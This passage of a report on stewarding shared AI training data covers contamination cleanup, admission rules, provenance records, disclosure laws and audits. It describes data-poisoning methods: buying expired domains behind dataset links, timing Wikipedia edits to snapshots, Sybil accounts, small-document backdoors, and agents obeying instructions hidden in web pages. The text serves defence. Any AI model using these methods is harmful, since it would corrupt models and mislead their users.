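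These findings suggest that a steward should keep the original human data and continue collecting more. It is less certain how large language models would fare over many rounds, because the multi-round experiments used small models and Kang and colleagues tested only one round.

### How much of the web is machine-made

In *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran a detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. About 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot showed signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew found such signs on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The second figure matters more for a pool that collects only recent pages.

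Signs of AI authorship also vary by type of site. In Pew's 2026 samples, they appeared on about 10% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. For January 2021, well before ChatGPT, the detector flagged 1.09% of .com pages and 0.57% of .edu pages. Most of those were presumably false alarms, so the current 1% for .edu and .gov pages may be mostly false alarms too.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a higher share from the firm Graphite, which checked 65,000 web addresses with a different detector and found that AI-written articles had roughly equalled human-written ones since November 2024. Graphite counted articles posted from 2020 onwards, whereas Pew's 10% covers pages of every age and kind. Both shares are far below a 2022 Europol estimate, also cited by Axios, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

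Neither figure measures the machine-made share of a training set. Pages differ greatly in length, and many contain almost no text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) could use only 58% of Common Crawl's 194.9 billion page captures, because the rest yielded fewer than 500 characters of clean text. Developers also filter pages before training, which could raise or lower the share.

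### Upkeep that works

Two NCBI collections show how much a steward's right to change records matters. GenBank is an archive, so NCBI can change or remove a sequence only with the submitter's permission. It has more freedom with RefSeq, where it replaced contaminated genomes with better versions, dropped others, and asked submitters to approve corrections.

Astashyn and colleagues report that this reduced contaminated DNA in RefSeq by 90% from its 2020 peak for eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) and by 53% for bacteria and archaea. Contamination now makes up about 0.01% of RefSeq. In GenBank the share is 0.16%, and it stayed steady from 2017 to 2023 despite better sequencing machines and software.

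Half of GenBank's contaminated DNA came from 161 of almost 1.6 million genomes, so a steward can achieve a lot by dealing with the worst cases first. NCBI marked 409 GenBank genomes as contaminated to warn users where it couldn't remove the contamination. A data pool could similarly keep every submission in an archive and train models on a cleaned release.

Cleaning is harder when experts disagree about the right answer. ClinVar, another NIH archive, collects laboratories' judgements on whether genetic variants cause disease. It gives each variant a star rating for how thoroughly people have reviewed it.

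| Stars | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|
| 0 | No submitter has explained the criteria it used |
| 1 | One submitter has given its criteria, or several have and they disagree |
| 2 | Two or more submitters have given their criteria and agree |
| 3 | An expert panel has reviewed the variant |
| 4 | The classification comes from a practice guideline |

When laboratories disagree, ClinVar marks the variant as conflicting and shows each laboratory's judgement, with the date of its last evaluation if the laboratory supplied one. Users can then leave out disputed variants or give old judgements less weight. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if two laboratories relied on the same article or one followed the other. Many entries also supported the mistaken identification of the sheep DNA as a bacterial protein.

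Clashing codes are easier for software to find. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research network, has its members convert patient records into a common format with standard codes. The records stay with each member. OHDSI's Data Quality Dashboard runs thousands of checks for invalid codes, missing values and implausible entries, such as a treatment dated before the patient's birth. For each check, it reports what share of the records failed and whether that share exceeds a set limit.

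A check may fail because of an error in the original record or in its conversion, so somebody at the hospital has to investigate. Inaccurate data can also pass. A check for implausible values would probably catch the mixed glucose units, but it would miss a scan with a wrong but believable label.

### Who pays for upkeep

Computing is no longer the main constraint on finding contamination. Steinegger and Salzberg estimated that a standard tool would need about 30,000 years of processor time to compare RefSeq with itself, but their program took five days on one machine with 32 processor cores. NCBI's newer tool screens most species' genomes in ten minutes or less. The main constraint is now the time of people who can judge doubtful cases, contact submitters and prepare corrected versions. The researchers behind the turkey genome did this work when Steinegger and Salzberg told them about the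 contamination.

Few contributors have much reason to maintain the pool's data unasked. Upkeep suffers from the same free riding as collection, and nobody notices when a label has not been rechecked.

NCBI could clean RefSeq because it is a public body with its own staff and budget. A pool without such support could charge its data users or ask funders to pay for curation, as the Fort Lauderdale agreement did. It could also require contributors to check their data before submitting them. NCBI offers its screening tool for free and in May 2023 began phasing it in for new submissions. Early checks make contributing more work, but they make sense because the laboratory still has the raw data and the people who produced them.

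Checks on arrival cannot catch a label that becomes wrong years later. The hospitals would need money every year to find such labels, and a grant that pays only for collecting scans would run out before many of the labels had gone out of date.

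## Who may add data to the pool

A steward has less cleaning to do if less bad data gets in. Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, suggests starting with who may contribute. Garrido-Merchán splits this principle into two parts for AI, defining the pooled resource and defining the community that governs it. Stewards of open collections often define only the resource.

Admission rules run from open to closed.

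| Rule | What it stops | What it costs | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may post | Almost nothing | Nothing at first, but more cleaning later | Nobody |
| Anyone may post and others review | Obvious junk, if reviewers keep up | Reviewers' time and a backlog | In effect, groups with few reviewers |
| Registered identity | One person posing as many | Identity checks and the safe storage of personal details | People without documents or with reason to stay anonymous |
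| Institutional sign-off | Lone outsiders and most invented members | Legal and administrative work | Individuals and small clinics |

### Lists of links that change after curation

The steward of a large image dataset often publishes only a web address and a caption for each picture, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and can raise copyright and privacy problems. Each data user then downloads the pictures from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how a stranger can change the contents of such a dataset after the steward has finished curating it. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. The next person to download the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption.

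"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists. An attack may need far fewer. In a simulation on the researchers' own copy of the dataset, replacing 1,000 images made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

Carlini and colleagues also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. The most suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request.

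They propose that the steward publish a hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does, so that the download program can discard any file that no longer matches. Six datasets have since added hashes, and the most popular download program can now check them. Three large datasets that came out after the paper's first version had no hashes. The check also discards good data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the others had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

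### Open hosting of datasets

Hosting the files in one place solves the problem of lapsed domains, but the steward still has to know who uploaded them. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets and models, anyone with an account can publish a dataset. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's program. Someone may also upload poisoned data without knowing it. If someone records an agent's work to train other agents, the recording can include the agent obeying instructions that an attacker hid on a web page.

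An account name is weak evidence of who uploaded a file. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face by Truffle Security, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys. The scan found 221,303 credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Most were for other services, but 237 gave write access on Hugging Face itself, and 70 gave administrator rights over an organisation there. Anyone who found one of these could have posted under somebody else's name.

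One of the working keys belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Somebody had pasted it into a chatbot, the conversation became part of a public dataset, and other users copied that dataset about 18 times. The person who pasted the key probably didn't know they were contributing data.

### Poisoning as protest

Most people whose writing and pictures train models never chose to contribute, and in 2026 some of them organised to spoil the data. In January, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting corrupted text. A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning started the same month and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

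One of the protesters' main objections is that data is collected without consent. Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, argues that blocking crawlers by their network addresses is an endless chase. He takes the Luddites as his model and points to Nightshade, a tool that invisibly alters pictures so that models trained on them make errors. Another objection is financial. *In the face of rampant AI* (Stuff, 2026), by three Monash University researchers, lists threats to jobs and copyright among the grievances and compares poisoning to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. Crawlers also use bandwidth that site owners pay for, and scraping has raised Wikipedia's costs.

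The Monash researchers think poisoning could be justified as civil disobedience, though its legality is unclear. They concede a serious objection: people trust AI systems too much, so a corrupted model hurts its users as well as its maker. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises the same worry about collateral damage. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that models are easy to manipulate but doubts that manipulating them counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

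The protesters may also have achieved little. Members of the Reddit group got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Such summaries normally draw on pages the search engine has just found, so poisoned training data probably wasn't the cause. The Monash researchers repeat the claim that 250 documents could compromise a model of any size, but those documents would create a backdoor that affects only people who type its trigger phrase. Scattered jokes have no trigger and must compete with all the accurate text on the same subject.

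Even if the protest does little damage, it shows a problem with treating the web as a commons. The fishers and farmers Ostrom studied had helped write their rules. Garrido-Merchán adds that a commons is unstable if it imposes burdens unrelated to the benefits. People who pay for the crawlers' traffic, fear for their income and had no say in the rules have little reason to feel a duty to keep the data clean.

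A steward who collects from such people can't count on the host site to remove false posts, either. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. That rule makes sense for human readers, who get the joke, but a crawler may collect the posts as fact. Asking permission, honouring refusals and sharing some of the proceeds would probably do more to reduce the motive for poisoning, although they would not satisfy people who object to AI altogether.

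### Repair after publication on Wikipedia

Anyone may edit most Wikipedia articles, and the change usually appears at once. Volunteers and approved bots then look for bad edits and undo them, and administrators can restrict pages that vandals often target. Carlini and colleagues measured how long these reversions took on the English edition over 18 months. About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, with an average of 2.5 hours. These figures leave out false statements that nobody noticed, so they measure how fast Wikipedia repairs the errors it finds, but not what share of errors it finds.

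A false sentence that stays on Wikipedia for five minutes does little harm to readers, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, Wikipedia made them on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker who edits the article just before then gets the false text into the snapshot, where it stays after moderators have corrected the live page.

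They cautiously estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. The estimate ignores bans and limits on editing rate, which would lower the figure. The median for the other languages they checked was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions are quicker to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict.

They proposed two fixes:

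- Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. An attacker would then have to guess the moment, and with an average repair time of 2.5 hours a false edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time.
- Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Compared with a delay of five minutes, this would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%.

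Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. Neither fix would catch an edit that looks true to moderators.

### Review before acceptance on Common Voice

In *Common Voice*, Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) explain that up to three people listen to each clip, and two matching votes admit or reject it. The sentences that volunteers read aloud also need approval from two of three reviewers.

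Suppose each vote on a bad clip is wrong with probability w, independently of the others. The clip gets in if the first two votes are both wrong, or if they split and the third is wrong:

w² + 2w²(1 − w) = 3w² − 2w³

If listeners make mistakes 10% of the time, they admit 2.8% of the bad clips.

A small check of English recordings suggests that the votes filter out junk. Saito, Uhlich and colleagues (2021) listened to 300 accepted and 300 rejected clips for *Training Speech Enhancement Systems with Noisy Speech Datasets*. None of the accepted clips was silent or pure noise, compared with 31 of the rejected ones. With a sample of this size, up to about 1% of all accepted clips could still be silent or pure noise. Almost half of the accepted clips had background noise, but accepting them wasn't a mistake, because speech recognisers have to cope with noise. The researchers did not check whether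 speakers had read the right words.

The same rule protects some languages much better than others because it depends on volunteers turning up to vote. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) lists the hours recorded in version 17.0, of which volunteers had validated 97% for Belarusian but only 4% for Bengali (54 of 1,273). Two years before that version, *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) counted 56 reviewed Bengali hours, then 14% of the total, so the recorded hours roughly tripled after that with almost no further review.

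Most of the unreviewed speech is probably usable. In the 2022 paper's survey of 720 random Bengali clips, at most 8.5% had defects such as muffled sound, stuttering or missing speech. Volunteers had rejected under 6% of the Pashto clips that had received enough votes by December 2025, according to figures from Jahani and colleagues. A data user who needs volume more than accuracy could reasonably take unreviewed clips, if nobody has a motive to attack the collection.

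Projects with money can check the reviewers too. *Speech-MASSIVE* (2024) paid native speakers to judge recordings and planted four clips from Common Voice among them. If a reviewer got any of the four wrong, all of that person's judgements were thrown out and redone by others. Such tests matter more when reviewers are paid, because pay also attracts people who want the money without doing the work.

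*AfriSpeech-200* (2023), a collection of African-accented English, put new recorders on probation. They could record at most 200 clips before hired reviewers checked 10 to 30 of them, and those who passed began to earn money. The project then paused each recorder at intervals of up to 200 clips, checked a random 10%, and barred anyone who had more than 30% of the checked clips voted down.

This works well against careless recorders but gives little protection from a patient attacker. Suppose 20 clips in each batch of 200 are poisoned and the reviewers can recognise every poisoned clip they check. They check 20 clips per batch and find two poisoned ones on average, far below the six the rule allows. After 13 batches the attacker has submitted 260 poisoned clips, and the reviewers have probably removed about 26 of them.

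Reviewers may not recognise poisoned data. Common Voice's volunteers, for example, judge whether a recording matches its sentence. If an attacker added a faint tone to a recording of a correctly read sentence, two honest listeners would have good reason to approve it.

### One person with many accounts

Voting rules and per-person limits assume that each account belongs to a different person. In a Sybil attack, somebody breaks this assumption by opening many accounts. Common Voice's data files identify speakers by account code, so the 6,654 speakers in the Pashto collection are 6,654 account codes, which may not all belong to different people.

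False accounts defeat the vote more easily than honest mistakes do. If one person's accounts cast 30% of the votes and always approve that person's fakes, then w is at least 0.3 and at least 22% of the fakes get in, even if every honest listener votes correctly. Common Voice also lets listeners skip clips, so someone with three accounts could upload fakes with one and use the other two to skip through the queue until those fakes appear. Two approvals would admit a fake before anyone else had heard it.

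People can also use extra accounts to get round limits per person. If each account can add at most 10 examples, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned examples has to open 25 accounts.

The steward can make accounts more expensive, for example by charging a joining fee, but a fee of $5 would put off many volunteers and cost the attacker only $125. Lowering the limit instead would remove most of the pool's data. Jahani and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.941, so the busiest tenth of Pashto speakers must have supplied at least 85% of the validated clips.

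A steward could instead give new accounts less weight until they have a record of good work, much as Wikipedia gives experienced editors more rights. An attacker can still build a record by making small, harmless contributions, and software makes this easy, but the delay gives reviewers time to notice accounts that always vote together.

On the open web, a website can serve the same purpose as a false account, because one operation can run many sites. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a sprawling group of Russian propaganda sites that NewsGuard analysts found was influencing popular chatbots. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. But a developer who counted each site in such a network as an independent source would mistake repetition by one operation for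 agreement.

### Named people and institutions

Checking identity documents makes it much harder for one person to open a second account and use it to gain extra votes or get around limits. It also gives the steward someone to contact when a batch turns out to be bad. But the steward then has to guard a list of names, and a leak could do more harm than the poisoning would have.

Some pools would lose many of their contributors if they required legal names. A Pashto speaker in Afghanistan may have good reason not to attach theirs to a recording of their voice. Common Voice asks speakers for their gender but doesn't require an answer, and 42% of its Pashto clips came without one. Some speakers may just have skipped the question, but the figure suggests that compulsory identification would meet resistance.

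Requiring institutional sign-off makes it much harder still to use a false identity, because inventing a hospital is harder than inventing a person. Under NIH's genomic data policy, for instance, an official at the investigator's institution has to certify a dataset before it goes into a repository such as dbGaP. The certification mainly covers legal compliance and participants' consent. It doesn't guarantee that the labels are right or that nobody has tampered with the files.

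This rule would probably keep strangers out of the ten hospitals' pool, but it would admit the hostile hospital, which is a real institution with an official who can sign. It would also admit an intruder who used a member's login. If members vote, the steward should decide whether a company that owns four hospitals gets one vote or four, since separately registered branches can act like false accounts.

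Sign-off is hardest on small contributors, because a clinic with 200 scans may need as much legal work as a hospital with 20,000. Yet the clinic may be the only source of scans from rural patients or older machines. The steward could let a larger member sponsor the clinic by handling its paperwork and reviewing its first batch.

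## Recording where data came from and proving it is unchanged

Admission rules determine whose data enters the pool. If a batch turns out to be bad a year later, the steward also needs to know who sent it and whether anyone has altered it since. Good records can show both, but not whether a scan labelled "no tumour" came from a patient without one.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different codes. Changing a single pixel in a scan produces an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. An auditor can check whether a scan has changed by hashing it again and comparing the new code with the original.

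That comparison won't reveal tampering if an intruder can replace the stored hash along with the scan. A digital signature guards against this. The hospital keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the hash with the private key to make a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. An outside body called a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the hospital.

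A manifest lists every file in a release of the pool, with its hash, label and contributor. In a versioned manifest, each release has a number and its manifest includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old release breaks its link to the next. If each of the ten hospitals keeps a copy of the latest manifest's hash, even the steward can't change past releases unnoticed.

Members can check that their own files are in a release without seeing anyone else's. The steward builds a Merkle tree by hashing each file, then hashing the results in pairs and repeating until one hash is left. In a pool of a million scans, a hospital needs only about 20 of these hashes to confirm that a particular scan is in the release.

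### One batch from the scanner to the training run

Suppose one hospital contributes 300 scans. Its records and the steward's might look like this.

| Step | Who keeps the record | What it contains | What an auditor can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The hospital, using the scanner's software | Each image's hash, the time and the machine | Whether the original image has changed |
| Labelling | The radiologist | The label and the image's hash, with a signature | Whose key signed the label and whether it has changed |
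| Removal of patient details | The hospital's data office | The old hash, the new hash and the program's version | Whether the same program turns the original into the same new file |
| Upload | The hospital | A signed list of the new hashes and labels | Whether this is the batch that the hospital signed |
| Release | The steward | The arrival time, any further edits and the manifest | Which releases contain the batch |
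| Training | The team training the model | The manifest's hash, the code version and the finished model's hash | Which release the team says it used |

Medical image files usually contain the patient's name, so the hospital has to make a copy without it for the pool, and the copy's hash doesn't match the one the scanner recorded. To check the copy, an auditor has to visit the hospital, run the program that removes the name on the original file, and see whether the result matches the pool's copy.

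If an intruder adds a faint mark to some scans on the steward's server, the files no longer match the hospital's signed list. If the intruder adds it inside the hospital before upload, the signature is valid, but an audit there can expose the mark because the original scans lack it. If the intruder controls the scanner's software, the first hash is computed from an image that is already marked, so every later check passes. The hospital should therefore hash images as early as it can. If the hospital cannot produce the originals, the steward has a reason to quarantine the batch.

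### What an intact record leaves open

The contaminated turkey genome in GenBank would have passed all these checks, because the file was unchanged and everyone knew who had submitted it. Likewise, a radiologist's signature on a label is valid even if the label is wrong.

Even the contributor's identity is not certain, because a signature shows only which key somebody used, and people lose control of keys. For example, Hugging Face's public datasets have contained working credentials.

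Records are most useful once somebody has found a bad file by other means. If a radiologist notices one marked scan, the steward can look up every other scan from the same machine, upload or employee. That might narrow a search of 10,000 scans to a batch of 300. The manifests then show which models may need retraining from a clean version.

### The security agencies' advice

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends much the same system. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under its recommendations, organisations should sign the original data, and whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Each lasting edit, even cropping an image, should become a new entry in a signed database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Before each training run, the organisation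 should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies also suggest buyers consider requiring a certificate that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. This is a weak assurance, because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign it. The agencies accept that cryptographic metadata alone can't establish that content is "true". They say web crawls have no original, curated version to hash, and they advise organisations that can't check such data themselves to avoid it until better safeguards exist.

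Some of the advice on poisoning now looks doubtful. NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments adding more sometimes strengthened a backdoor. The agencies also suggest that a gradual loss of accuracy usually means the world has changed, while an abrupt loss points to an attack. But a backdoor may cause no loss of accuracy until someone uses the trigger.

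The guidance is voluntary and reports no trials of its recommendations. The lack of trials matters less for hashes and signatures, which use well-tested cryptography, than for the advice on detecting poisoned data.

### Describing a dataset

A hash identifies a file but doesn't explain what it is. For that, stewards write documentation, and several standards exist:

- A datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, describes in prose why somebody made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and how they distribute and maintain it.
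- Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts a dataset's description into a form that software can read. It covers the licence, the creators, the structure of the records and the files, including their hashes.
- The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has a set of provenance standards for data that businesses exchange. They cover the data's source, its history and the uses that its owner allows.

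All three depend on somebody filling in the fields correctly. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, tested how well people record a dataset's licence, one of the simplest facts about it. They traced 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning back to the original papers and repositories and compared the licences they found with those listed on three popular sites.

| Site | No licence listed | Listing more permissive than the researchers' finding |
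|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |

The two columns overlap because a listing with no licence also counts as too permissive if the dataset's authors restricted its use. On Hugging Face, 217 of the 505 overly permissive listings are of this kind. Another 164 showed a licence allowing commercial use, although the researchers could find no licence from the authors. The remaining 124 showed a looser licence than the authors had chosen. Mahari and colleagues think people often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

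After their search, 31% of the datasets still had no identifiable licence. Missing licences were becoming less common, though. They found no licence for roughly 50 to 80% of datasets released before 2022, compared with 12% of those from 2023.

A wrong licence is a legal problem and does not make a model misbehave, but the repackaging that loses licences also loses sources. Developers combine hundreds of datasets into a collection, others build on it, and people end up citing only the latest version. Volunteers had to go through about 500 papers to trace the text to its original sources, and could still describe some datasets only as undisclosed web scrapes. If a scraped site had supplied poisoned data, a steward using the collection would have had little chance of finding it from the documentation.

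### What European law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act, under which OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their training data, covers all developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a summary must contain. For text, the developer states only whether the total is under 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The detail required about sources varies.

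| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of any that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or another type |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones that are publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
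| The developer's own web crawling | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users | Which of the developer's services supplied data, and its type |
| Output of other AI models | Which models produced it |

Small firms may list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

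The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

Many developers disclose less than the template asks for. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers using Common Crawl did not state which version they used, so outsiders could not look up which pages that version contained.

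Even complete summaries would be a poor way to find a poisoned source. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens from public datasets, it could leave out the name of any dataset below 300 billion tokens. That is more text than Souly and colleagues used to train their largest poisoned model. Sites that reach the developer through Common Crawl don't have to appear in the list of domains, because the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset. If the developer's own crawler visited 10 million domains, the top 10% would include a million, and an attacker could stay off the list by spreading the poison over many small sites.

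The summaries are more useful when researchers already know that a well-known dataset contains poison, because they can see which developers list it and warn them. The law was meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, not to find poison, and the AI Office does not check whether a developer used a particular work. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template even as a tool for enforcing rights, because it accepts broad ranges instead of exact figures on size, composition and provenance.

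### California's law and the challenge to it

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering at least twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the data's sources, when it was collected and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). This summary is even less likely than the European one to identify a single bad website.

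Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general just before the law took effect. xAI argues that datasets are valuable because they are secret and that forcing disclosure is unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. In July the state replied that the law only requires factual information that helps consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal was still pending that month. CAIDP, which supports the law, said on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a ruling later in the year.

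The result could also affect other states' laws. According to Lawfare, much depends on how strictly the court applies constitutional free speech protections to compulsory disclosure.

### Proving which data trained a model

The last row of the hospitals' table records only what the training team says, so the team could list the clean release and train on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved during training, and the auditor applies several tests.

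One test prevents the developer from inventing a suitable dataset after training. The developer hashes every training example, adds a random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example would therefore produce a different order, which would not fit the saved weights.

Another test relies on memory. Just after a model trains on an example, it predicts that example unusually well. The auditor measures this as

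M = L̄ − L(d)

where L(d) is the model's error on example d and L̄ is its average error on examples kept out of training. If the developer's account is true, M should jump between the copy saved before the model trained on d and the copy saved after it. If the developer skipped the example or made up the saved weights, there is usually no jump.

The auditor also looks for unusually large changes between saved copies and repeats suspicious stretches of training. Small differences between machines keep the weights from ever matching exactly, so the auditor accepts a result within a set tolerance.

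Testing memorization on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run, and repeating any part of the training adds to that. The main experiments used a language model with 124 million parameters, and others used models with up to 1 billion. The tests detected faked weights and a record spliced together from two training runs. They also detected 5% more data, taken from computer code, that the researchers had secretly added to one stretch of training.

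Poison can be much smaller than that. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% is roughly 25 million. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment held 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth as much. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors. It also wouldn't flag poison in the declared dataset, because the developer would have truthfully reported what it used.

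The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own output, because the data don't exist when training begins. The auditor needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, as well as access to everything the developer would most like to keep private. The researchers suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. For small models, cryptographers have since built zero-knowledge proofs of training, which let an auditor verify the training without seeing the data. The hospitals can agree to share one training server, so it would be simpler for them to let the steward run the training and keep the log.

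### Privacy, secrecy and paperwork

Detailed records can expose people. Hashing a patient number hides it poorly, because a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers in about an hour and find the match. A permanent record also conflicts with a patient's right to have data deleted. The hospital can solve most of this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeping that number secret. If it later deletes the record and the random number, the hash left in the manifest reveals nothing useful. A Pashto speaker could sign recordings with a key that isn't linked to a name, so the steward could group that person's clips without knowing who they are.

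The trade-secret objection has some merit when disclosure is public, because a full list of crawled domains would help competitors and let attackers see which lapsed domains to buy. The objection is weaker when disclosure is to an auditor who must keep the details confidential. A developer could also publish only the hash of its manifest. Competitors would learn nothing from the hash, but a regulator who later demanded the manifest could check it against the hash and detect any edits.

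Record-keeping is a heavier burden for small contributors, relative to what they supply. Yet AIAL gives its best grades to summaries from the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which are much smaller than Google or OpenAI. Both build open models and so have less to hide, which suggests that willingness matters more than money for publishing a summary. A rural clinic, however, may have nobody who knows how to manage a signing key. The steward can supply an upload program that hashes and signs the data automatically, so the clinic only has to enter what software can't work out, such as who labelled the scans.

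The origin of a text is harder to track once a model has rewritten it. A rephrased web page has a different hash from the original and may share few sentences with it. A developer that does the rewriting itself can record the original's hash, the model, the instructions and the new hash. If somebody else rewrote the page before the crawler found it, that history is usually lost. The rewriting model can also add something of its own, as in the experiment where another model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. The European Commission only partly addresses this problem, because its section on synthetic data excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich a dataset. A developer could therefore clean its data with a compromised model without having to name that model there.

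## Checking contributions by audit, filter and comparison

A signed record shows who sent a scan but not whether its label is correct. The simplest way to check labels is to have people review a random sample of what members send. In a very large pool, such a sample will probably miss a few hundred poisoned items, so stewards also use software filters and compare members with one another.

### Random audits

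If k of a pool's N documents are bad and a reader checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad document is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 250 of 100 million documents are bad, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of coming across at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1.2 million, which is roughly ten years' work at a minute each. That would turn up only three of the 250 on average. If the auditor recognises one as bad and the pool has good records, that one could be enough to trace the rest.

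Audits work much better against fabrication, because a fabricator earns more by sending more fakes. If 30% of a hospital's scans are fake, ten scans picked at random include at least one fake 97% of the time.

Audits also suit small pools. Suppose the hostile hospital sends 10,000 scans, 250 of them marked. A random sample of 120 has about a 95% chance of including a marked scan, so the steward could check all ten hospitals by rereading 1,200 scans. A radiologist who overlooks the faint mark may still notice the false label, but only on marked scans that show a tumour. If half of them do, the steward needs to sample about 240 scans per hospital for the same chance of including one.

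Sampling each member separately does not reduce the amount of reading in the large pool. If 10,000 members each sent 10,000 documents, reading 120 from each would again mean reading 1.2 million. The steward can read less only if there is reason to focus on certain members, such as those who are new or whose data a filter has flagged.

### Automated filters

A filter scores every item and flags those beyond a threshold. Its recall is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags.

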